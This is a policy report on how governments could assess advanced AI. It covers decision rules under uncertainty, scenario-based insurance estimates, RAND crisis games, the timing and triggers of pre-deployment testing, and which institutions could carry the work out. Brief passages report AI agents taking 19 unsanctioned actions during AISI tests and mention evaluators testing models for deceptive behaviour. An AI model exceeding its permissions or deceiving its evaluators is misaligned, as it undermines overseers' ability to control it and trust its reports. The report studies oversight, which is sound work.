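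Advanced AI does not clearly meet the last condition. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A government that applied maximin to every conceivable catastrophe could also spend everything on a few of them and have nothing left for less terrible but very likely dangers. Past uses of maximin also give reason for caution. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power, but Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

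In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, though attractive under certain conditions. By 2024 he had turned those conditions into two questions that officials can often answer without probabilities: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad cases, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Officials should allow a technology that might bring $2 billion a year and could at worst lose $10 million. If the worst case is a catastrophe and waiting to learn more is imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. He does not claim to have solved the problem, and he ends his essay with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

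Farber's preferred rule also considers the best case. The official gives the worst outcome a weight of α and the best outcome a weight of 1 − α. Suppose, again with invented figures, that unrestricted release of a powerful model would gain $500 billion at best and lose $900 billion at worst, while a restricted release would gain $100 billion at best and lose $50 billion at worst. In billions of dollars, the first option is worth 500 − 1,400α and the second 100 − 150α, so the official should prefer restriction if α is more than 0.32.

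This method usefully separates the political judgment of how pessimistic to be from the technical judgments, and leaves the political one to people whom voters can hold responsible. But the answer depends heavily on which worst case the analysts think plausible enough to include, so whoever chooses that case can largely decide the outcome. If the worst loss from unrestricted release were $9 trillion instead of $900 billion, an official who gave it a weight of only 0.05 would still choose restriction.

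### Policies that survive many futures

Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, tests a policy against many possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the policy under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, redesign it to cope with them and run the model again. They end up with a policy that does reasonably well in most of the modelled futures and a list of those in which it still fails. For example, they might find that a retraining programme works unless firms replace more than 3 percent of jobs a year, and officials would then know to monitor that rate.

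Sytsma came close to this when he modelled thousands of possible futures to compare automation policies, according to RAND (2025). But Ziosi and colleagues regard the method as largely untested for frontier AI. Analysts can vary every number in a model and still miss a danger that nobody put into it. They also can't tell from the runs how likely a policy is to fail, because the runs are a sample of assumptions, so a policy that fails in 5 percent of them does not necessarily have a 5 percent chance of failing.

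Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is a simpler tool for exploring possible economies. Readers set their own assumptions about how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it. In the tool's scenarios, if AI raises growth to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers face worse pay and job prospects. The results show what follows from each assumption, but they are not evidence that any of the assumptions are true.

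### Scenarios for insurers to price

All these methods start from a list of possible outcomes, and for advanced AI that list is incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend it. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. It aims to identify as many of the third kind as possible and to quantify them.

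The American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the direction of the wind, so that insurers could work out which of their customers' buildings the caesium would contaminate.

For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, and a separate group of experienced underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. Multiplying the two gives an expected yearly loss. Suppose the underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a one in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion. The expected loss is $400 million a year. If analysts without the exercise had only a 25 percent chance of thinking of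 the attack, their estimates would leave out an average of $300 million of that yearly loss. The agency would publish the story and the estimates, then start on another story.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write disaster scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their probability, because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is. Underwriters who didn't help write a scenario may notice that it depends on several improbable steps and give it a very low probability. Each scenario should also include a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, and a government with a warning system could have checked laboratories for the ingredients. A scenario can therefore help identify preventive measures even if the underwriters' estimates are poor.

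The estimates could well be poor. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimated the size of the loss, which they could work out from their own contracts, so it is weak evidence that underwriters can estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened. Their estimates cannot be checked against an outcome, and separating the underwriters from the writers achieves little if the underwriters share the writers' alarm. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack often leads to others, and that writers may prefer dramatic events. Malicious people could also learn from published stories. The method leaves out the benefits of AI, and its proponents warn that one horrifying scenario should not by itself lead to the strictest possible regulation.

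### RAND's 26 games

The crisis simulations that led RAND to call for independent evaluation of advanced AI were tabletop games, usually with 10 to 16 players for two hours. RAND ran them between April 2025 and May 2026 to explore how people might respond to a crisis caused by artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most of what people can do. In each game, players reasoned through a response to such a crisis. The two scenarios concerned an economic crisis and the position of business and civil society. Note-takers filled in a standard form, and RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes before researchers reviewed the result.

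Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than unemployment insurance or retraining could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. They found no good response to competition with China, because faster AI adoption could worsen unrest at home and slower adoption could mean losing ground abroad. The resulting recommendations include emergency spending that legislators authorise in advance, written plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, and trials of a universal basic income or a shorter working week.

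The games are not evidence that mass unemployment is coming, since a scenario about economic collapse will naturally produce concern about the safety net. The 26 games are also not independent observations, because the same institution designed them all around two scenarios and invited similar kinds of people. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, says they are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict what will happen.

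The games are better at revealing which decisions officials would face and what they would want to know. According to RAND, players of a separate game about AI and biological weapons proposed better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread and earlier warning of outbreaks. These proposals are a useful starting point for calculating the value of information, which requires a decision that the information might change. An agency could also run the same game with two groups of players and give only one group, for example, monthly figures on firms that have stopped hiring. If both groups made the same choices in repeated games, the agency would have some reason to spend its money on other data.

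## When to assess, and how often

Information can improve a decision only if it arrives before officials have to decide. In a regulatory impact assessment, analysts estimate a proposed rule's effects once, before the government adopts it. This works because a rule stays the same until somebody amends it. But companies release new AI models every few months and people keep finding new uses for old ones, so a government has to decide for itself when to start assessing advanced AI and how often to repeat the assessment.

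### Two dilemmas about timing

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* why it is hard to decide when to start assessing a technology. While a technology is young, a government could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of the motor car, whose worst effect, an early British royal commission thought, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

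Better forecasting would solve only part of the early problem. Many effects appear only after companies build products around a technology and large numbers of people rely on them, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. The late problem also varies in severity. Barnett describes 15 ways he thinks governments could lose control of AI. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies, and six as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI.

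For advanced AI, both problems occur at once. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so it is already late to shape the habit of using chatbots, but it is still early to assess next year's models, which nobody has trained yet.

The user figure comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) soon took up the term.

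Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and his colleagues add that a bad policy can too. A government that acts on a hunch may create an agency, a reporting form and an industry of consultants that are hard to abolish if the hunch proves wrong.

To keep technology under control, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives available. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling fault him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects or how those people could gain influence over it.

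Officials can often judge how hard a model's release would be to undo before they know whether releasing it is a mistake, and this can help them decide when to assess it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government with limited staff should therefore test a downloadable model thoroughly before release, and can rely more on monitoring for a model that stays on the developer's computers.

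### How long assessments take

The best figures on duration concern environmental impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of them. The median time was 26 months for statements finished in 2024 and 34 months for 2019 to 2024 as a whole. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, but agencies met it for only 41 percent of the statements they finished in 2024, many of which they had started before the deadline existed.

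Regulatory impact assessments vary more in how long they take. In the United States, the usual comment period and one full-length OIRA review take about five months, not counting the time to draft the rule and its analysis. The European Commission published its policy paper on AI in February 2020 and its proposal for the AI Act, with the impact assessment, 14 months later. Major technology assessments by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment usually took one to two years.

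AI institutes' assessments take days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days early in 2026. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. The list needs some caution because an AI model compiled it, miclchen checked only some entries, and most companies disclose no duration. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) supports the GPT-5 figure, reporting that the longest continuous access for outside testers was between two and three weeks.

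Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Shorter tests can leave evaluators unable to give a formal assessment. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

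METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, gives a rough idea of how much AI advances during each kind of assessment. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) during an assessment that takes *m* months.

| Assessment | Duration | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | 0.02 | 1.02 times |
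| AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days | 0.07 | 1.05 times |
| METR's test of GPT-5 | 3 weeks | 0.17 | 1.13 times |
| Minimum period in the EU code | 20 business days | 0.23 | 1.17 times |
| US comment period and one OIRA review | 5 months | 1.25 | 2.4 times |
| European Commission's work on the AI Act, from policy paper to proposal | 14 months | 3.5 | 11 times |
| Technology assessment | 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times |
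| Median environmental impact statement, 2024 | 26 months | 6.5 | 91 times |

If a parliament commissioned an 18-month study of AI when the best models could finish a week's work, they would be able to finish about five months' work by the time the report arrived. An agency can spend two years assessing a dam because the dam's design changes little in that time.

The extrapolation is rough. Estimates of the doubling time differ. Over an 18-month study, METR's estimate of 3.6 months implies 32-fold growth, while AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks implies 14-fold growth. The trend may also change. Bengio and his colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply before 2030. The horizon also overstates what models can do on work that requires judgment.

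Task length is also a poor measure of effects on society. The share of American firms using AI barely changed between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, a period longer than the time horizon takes to double. A finding about what models can do may be out of date in four months, while a finding about how many firms use them may hold for a year. For voice cloning, officials would have to check often how long a recording a criminal needs to copy a voice, but much less often how parents react when a child's voice asks for money.

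### What should start an assessment

A government could assess every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, measured in computing operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and a 2023 American executive order used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that compute thresholds are appealing because more computing has predictably produced better models, few companies can afford it, and officials can track the chips. A compute threshold is also the only common trigger that can start an assessment before a model exists.

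But developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to the training total. Training is becoming more efficient too. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, if a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take about 0.7 × 10^25 a year later, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk would no longer cover it.

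Officials could instead use measured capability to decide when to assess a model, as many companies do. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks from more capable models. Most of these documents set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. But someone has to test a model's capability to find out whether it needs further assessment. Capability tests also miss harms that don't depend on capability. Bengio and his colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

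Both triggers can miss what a company does with a model before selling it, as OpenAI's Medicare and Hugging Face breaches showed. A rule could require an assessment before a company gives a new model access to the internet or to the company's own systems. Officials would depend on the company to report honestly when it gives that access, and they would learn little about the model's effects on the public.

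Public release is much easier to see, which is why AI institutes have built their work around it. But the developer chooses the date, and the evaluators get whatever time is left. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can also leave an institute out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from such tests. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

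Another possible trigger is the share of the economy a system reaches. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. A trigger based on reach would cover a model of ordinary ability that half the country's hospitals depend on. It would come too late for a rare but severe harm, because one criminal group can do great damage with a tool that hardly anyone else uses.

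Incidents attract political attention more reliably than statistics do. During tests on 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and identified no real-world harm. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law on testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But somebody has to notice an incident, and a gradual fall in junior hiring never produces one.

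Assessments on a fixed calendar don't need an event to trigger them, and officials can plan staff and budgets around them, but they miss whatever happens between dates. The first two editions of Bengio's report came out 13 months apart, which is a little over three doublings. The second, published in February 2026, reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, the best models METR tested were finishing week-long tasks about half the time. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than half the time, which accounts for part of the gap, but an official still relying on the February figure would have been badly out of date.

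Each trigger misses something different, so a government should run a short test whenever any one of several triggers occurs, and do the slower work on a fixed schedule. The short tests would need a manageable number of staff. If ten developers each released six models a year, and each test took five people 20 working days, an institute would need about 27 full-time testers.

### Combining a quick test, a regular review and a standing data series

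| Part | What starts it | How long it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | A release, internal use with internet access, high training compute or an incident | Up to 20 working days | A short finding on what has changed since the last model, with an expiry date |
| Regular review | The calendar, once a year | About three months | A judgment on effects, benefits and existing policies |
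| Standing data series | Nothing, because it never stops | Monthly | Figures on use, jobs, fraud and incidents, collected in the same way each time |

The data series should start first because nobody can collect its early figures later. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94 percent accuracy. One introduced the system in random order and recorded every time a doctor overruled it. The other let doctors use it when they liked and kept no comparison. Years later, only the first hospital can show whether the system helped. Similarly, a government that waits for a reason to count firms' use of AI will lack the early figures it needs for comparison.

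Suppose the monthly figures show that the share of scam calls with cloned voices has risen from 10 to 20 percent. Officials respond by quickly testing the voice tools on sale, and find that a ten-second recording is now enough to make a convincing copy of a voice. Banks begin to delay unusual transfers while officials gather more evidence. At the next annual review, officials compare losses before and after the banks made this change and decide whether the delays are worth the inconvenience to honest customers.

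If a yearly review took three months to write, some of its evidence would be 15 months old when the next review replaced it. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown about 13 times over that period. Reviews every six months would cut the age of the evidence to nine months and the growth to almost five times, but the same staff would spend half the year writing. Yearly reviews are probably enough for jobs and fraud, where the data change slowly, as long as quick tests keep the findings on capability up to date.

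Srivastava and Sah go further and want organisations to decide when to reassess a system by how quickly the evidence becomes outdated, rather than by the calendar. This suits the quick tests, but a fixed date stops anyone from postponing the annual review by claiming that little has changed.

### Can continuous assessment reach a verdict?

Assessment that continues indefinitely may never lead to a decision. Officials who fear blame can ask for one more study, and companies that dislike a finding can say the next model will be different. Bengio's reports deliberately make no policy recommendations. Even Collingridge, who thought scrutiny should last as long as people could still debate a technology, warned that criticism might never end.

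Central banks set interest rates on dates announced in advance, even though statisticians later revise some of the data behind those decisions. An assessment of AI can work the same way if officials write down at the start which decision it is for, when they will make that decision, and what happens if the evidence is still unclear by then. The last is a political choice, because developers gain from delay if a release can go ahead with a test unfinished, while officials can block a product by doing nothing if the release must wait.

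Srivastava and Sah express this as a rule: take decision *D* if Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*). Conf(*D* | *E*) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence *E* supports the decision, and τ(*D*) is the level of confidence required, which the organisation must set beforehand. Letting a model control a hospital's ventilators would need a higher level than letting it answer the hospital's phones. If the evidence falls short, the organisation can postpone the decision, add temporary safeguards or admit that it cannot yet justify the decision. The rule makes it harder to raise the standard after an unwelcome result. But they leave open how to calculate the confidence, so two officials could read the same evidence and arrive at 0.6 and 0.9.

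Officials can stop collecting evidence before a decision once no plausible result would change it. Suppose a rule that delays unusual bank transfers is worth its cost whenever fraud losses exceed £1 million a month, and estimates range from £2 million to £6 million. Officials can adopt the rule without waiting for a better estimate, then use the data series to check whether losses later fall below £1 million.

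Treating an assessment as final can also leave an error uncorrected. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, became the basis for a safe exposure limit that was wrong. The error was hard to challenge because a few experts dominated the field. If the limit had come with an expiry date, officials would at least have had to review the evidence.

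Provisional findings create uncertainty for people who rely on them, such as a hospital that buys an AI system for five years when its safety finding lapses every four months. Officials can reduce this uncertainty by letting a product stay in use while they retest it after a finding expires, and by publishing in advance which results would change its status. Retesting offers weaker protection for downloadable models, because copies can't be recalled after a bad result.

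## Which institutions could carry it out

Somebody has to produce the quick tests, annual review and monthly figures year after year. In a regulatory impact assessment, the agency that wants the rule writes the analysis and a central office such as OIRA checks it. Nobody in government proposes the spread of advanced AI, so no agency is the obvious author of an assessment. A government has to give the job to an existing body or create a new one.

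Any institution that does this work needs enough skilled staff to design tests and studies and to recognise bad ones. It needs access to unreleased models and companies' records, and enough independence to publish findings that embarrass a company or a minister without losing its funding. It needs a broad remit, because a team that studies only weapons will not notice falling wages. It also needs continuity, because a data series that stops after three years loses most of its value.

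These qualities often conflict. Companies share more with a body they trust not to embarrass them, and ministers fund a body more generously when it supports their policies, so a body may have to give up some of its independence to get access or money.

### Who audits other high-risk industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical AI tests. They based their advice on nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

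The paper uses "audit" broadly, to include tests, inspections and monitoring. It divides every audit into three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and records who does each. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to what they call criticality. An audit is critical if the product could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are uncertain, if a company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the evidence is dangerous in the wrong hands. Public bodies did more of the work in the more critical industries. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, because there were fewer to audit.

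The paper derives a three-step procedure for advanced AI from this pattern. Officials first ask whether an audit is critical. If it is not, they ask who already has the staff, skill and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. They then choose the type of auditor that fits the answers. Suppose an audit tests whether a model without safety filters could help someone make a virus. The harm could be enormous, nobody knows how likely it is, the test takes specialists weeks, and the results would be useful to a terrorist. A public body or government-appointed experts should therefore do the test. An audit of how the model's developer handles complaints raises none of these problems, and accounting firms already do similar work, so a private firm can do it.

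Under the resulting division, public bodies would take part directly in critical tests, especially "white-box" tests, in which evaluators examine a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight would audit AI companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard "black-box" tests, which only require asking the model questions and examining its answers.

The evidence for this division is weaker than the procedure makes it look. The researchers scored each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors, using proxies such as the length of international technical standards to measure how uncertain the risks are. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and radio devices 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that runs from just above credit ratings to above nuclear plants. A government that doubts AI is dangerous and one that fears it could therefore reach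 opposite answers using the same procedure. Some of the proxies are also doubtful. The paper rates the potential harm from medical software as high because of an entry in Britain's National Risk Register about accidents with dangerous goods, although that entry should count as low on the paper's own scale.

Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assumed that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry, and they acknowledged that politics and history shaped the regimes too. Aviation shows why the lack of measurement matters. It ranks second for public involvement, but American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The nine cases are good evidence of how governments oversee dangerous industries, but weak evidence that governments should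 oversee AI the same way. All nine regimes check whether companies follow rules, and none estimates what an industry does to society, so they are a better guide to testing AI models than to measuring AI's effects on wages or fraud.

### How many people it would take

The paper also estimates how many staff a public body would need. Its main method is to divide the number of auditing staff in each American regime by the industry's revenue, then multiply that ratio by the American revenue of advanced AI, which it puts at $25 billion in 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration has about 29 auditing staff per billion dollars, which implies roughly 720 for advanced AI.

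| Regime | Auditing staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, company accounts | 30 or fewer each | under 30 each |

The nuclear figure is the least reliable because it divides a rough count of 40 people by a guess at the revenue of a very small market, so a small error in that guess changes the result a lot. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed, as Stein and colleagues admit. If AI revenue quadrupled and the number of models stayed the same, by this method four times as many people would be needed to test them.

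The researchers based a second estimate on a survey of 11 people who work on AI audits at companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. If the risks proved high, the respondents expected each of the four most demanding kinds of model test to occupy 10 to 100 people for a month per model. Running all four on 12 models a year would require 40 to 400 full-time staff. Both methods are crude, but together they make it plausible that, as the paper concludes, a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditors if the risks stay high and the market stays concentrated. The 27 testers who could handle short tests of 60 models a year would be only a small part of that staff.

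### Parliamentary offices

The US Congress authorised its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and first funded it in the 1974 fiscal year. Six senators and six representatives governed it, split evenly between the parties. Over two decades it produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain and health care to lie detectors. None of the other candidates has covered such a wide range of subjects. In its last year the office was limited to 143 staff and had a budget of $21.9 million, more than $40 million in today's money.

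Critics had called the Office of Technology Assessment unnecessary since at least 1980, when a journalist's book on government waste accused it of duplicating work done elsewhere. After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, some called it wasteful and biased against their party, and Congress ended its funding in 1995. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican who disagreed, said Congress was cutting off unbiased knowledge about science. The two parties had equal seats on the office's board to keep it fair, but Congress set its budget by ordinary majority vote.

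Congress later rebuilt some of this capacity inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. A small pilot programme in 2002 became a full team with 49 staff in 2019 and has since grown to more than 100. The team is harder to abolish than a separate office, because Congress depends on the rest of the GAO.

There is a similar contrast in Europe. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium abolished its technology institute from January 2013, after 13 years, and moved the work and several employees to a larger research institute. A Dutch minister founded the Rathenau Institute in 1986, and it still operates. It has belonged to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences since 1994, which keeps it at some distance from whichever parties hold a majority. These few cases cannot prove that belonging to a larger institution protects an assessor, but when two parliaments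 closed their own assessment offices, the work survived in both places by moving to a larger institution.

For assessing advanced AI, parliamentary offices have the advantages of breadth and independence from ministers. However, companies can decline to answer their questions, and the offices have never had laboratories for testing models. They could write the annual review of AI's effects but would need another body to run the tests.

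### AI institutes in Washington and London

The American and British AI institutes have the testers that parliamentary offices lack. The two now differ greatly in size and stability.

The American centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been acting director. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its findings.

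Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which would justify secrecy and draw attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

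Others reply that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because a centre has little influence if nobody senior listens to it, and $10 million pays for only 40 people if each costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads. But unless the centre also publishes, its influence inside the White House does not help the public or Congress, and nobody outside can tell whether the arrangement has changed its findings.

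In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. At $250,000 per person, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, so only the larger sum comes near the hundreds that Stein and colleagues expect.

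Britain's institute has had an easier time. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and the Labour government elected the following year kept it, though with a narrower remit. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute, as its *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes. In the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may want a competent tester because its approval reassures customers. They may also prefer a voluntary institute to a regulator.

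The British institute still depends on companies for access, as Anthropic showed when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The October package also creates a different kind of dependence, through a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will mainly detect biological threats rather than judge its donors, but if it found that one of their models helped people make pathogens, it would have to report on a company that supplied much of its equipment. An AI institute that accepted credits on this scale would face the same problem with every test.

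### Promoting and assessing under one roof

Both institutes belong to government departments that also want their countries' AI companies to succeed. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and regulate the plants' safety. In 1957 it published a study of a severe reactor accident near a large city, with an estimate of up to 3,400 deaths. When its experts updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the much larger reactors that companies were planning, they found that the possible losses were far higher. The commission did not publish these results, and the public saw them only in 1973.

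Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave research and promotion to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

A body responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for power plants that run safely, so it has reason to be slow. For decades, critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of being too slow, and in 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. An assessor of AI can avoid part of this problem if the law requires it to measure benefits as well as harms.

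The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that the decision to publish matters more than which department an institution belongs to. The experts the commission chose did competent work on the update, but it was not published. A government could leave its AI institute where it is and protect it by appointing the director for a fixed term, funding the institute through its own budget line, and giving the public a legal right to its findings by a set date, with only dangerous details removed. American car safety officials already work in a similar way. They crash-test cars and publish the results, although they belong to a transport department that also wants a healthy car industry.

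### Regulators, audit offices and risk registers

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks have long been stable institutions, and they have legal powers to inspect the companies they supervise. They also know what harm looks like in their field. A medicines regulator, for example, would immediately understand the consequences of a diagnostic model missing one tumour in 20.

Some regulators are much better equipped to inspect than others. Stein and colleagues reproduce a 2019 count by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo of the lawyers and the staff who monitor companies at several agencies. Monitors made up 98 percent of the combined total at the Food and Drug Administration and 93 percent at the Federal Aviation Administration. They made up 3 percent at the Federal Trade Commission, which is now investigating several AI companies, and 0 percent at the agency that enforces laws against job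 discrimination. Agencies staffed mostly by lawyers can investigate complaints well, but they are poorly placed to notice problems that nobody has complained about.

No sector regulator can fully assess a general-purpose model by itself. A medicines regulator would examine only how the model reads medical scans, and a banking regulator only how it screens loan applications.

Audit offices are more independent than AI institutes. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve, and federal agencies must generally give the GAO their records. The GAO has no comparable right to enter a private AI company, so it could check an AI institute's work but not replace the institute. If CAISI stops publishing, the GAO can ask to see the unpublished reports and tell Congress whether anyone altered them.

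National risk registers, in which governments rank possible emergencies, cover many kinds of risk but have almost no research capacity. The British register rates each risk by likelihood and impact, so a civil nuclear accident is listed as "catastrophic" with a likelihood below 0.2 percent. Stein and colleagues, who used the 2023 edition to compare industries, found no usable entry for advanced AI. Even if one were added, a register suits sudden events better than gradual changes such as a decline in junior hiring, and it does not record benefits. It would mainly be useful for passing other bodies' findings to the officials who plan for floods, pandemics and power cuts.

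### Independent verification organisations

A government could also have private organisations check AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who had proposed public monitoring of AI with Whittlestone two years earlier, made the best-known argument for this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to elected officials. They propose that elected governments decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

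This arrangement could bring in far more skill than a government can hire at public-sector salaries. It works best where results appear quickly. If a licensed body supervises driverless cars badly, crashes will soon show it. With rare disasters, the government might not discover bad supervision until too late. If a strict verifier keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and a careless one lets it rise to 1 percent, the careless one would still have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record over ten years. Clark also has an interest in the argument because his company would be a customer in this market, though that does not refute it.

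Competition among verifiers is safe only if they do not compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies are a warning, because the companies that issued mortgage bonds paid for the ratings, and many top-rated bonds collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Hadfield and Clark want the government to supervise the private regulators closely enough to prevent this. Another safeguard is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Stein and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and others in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

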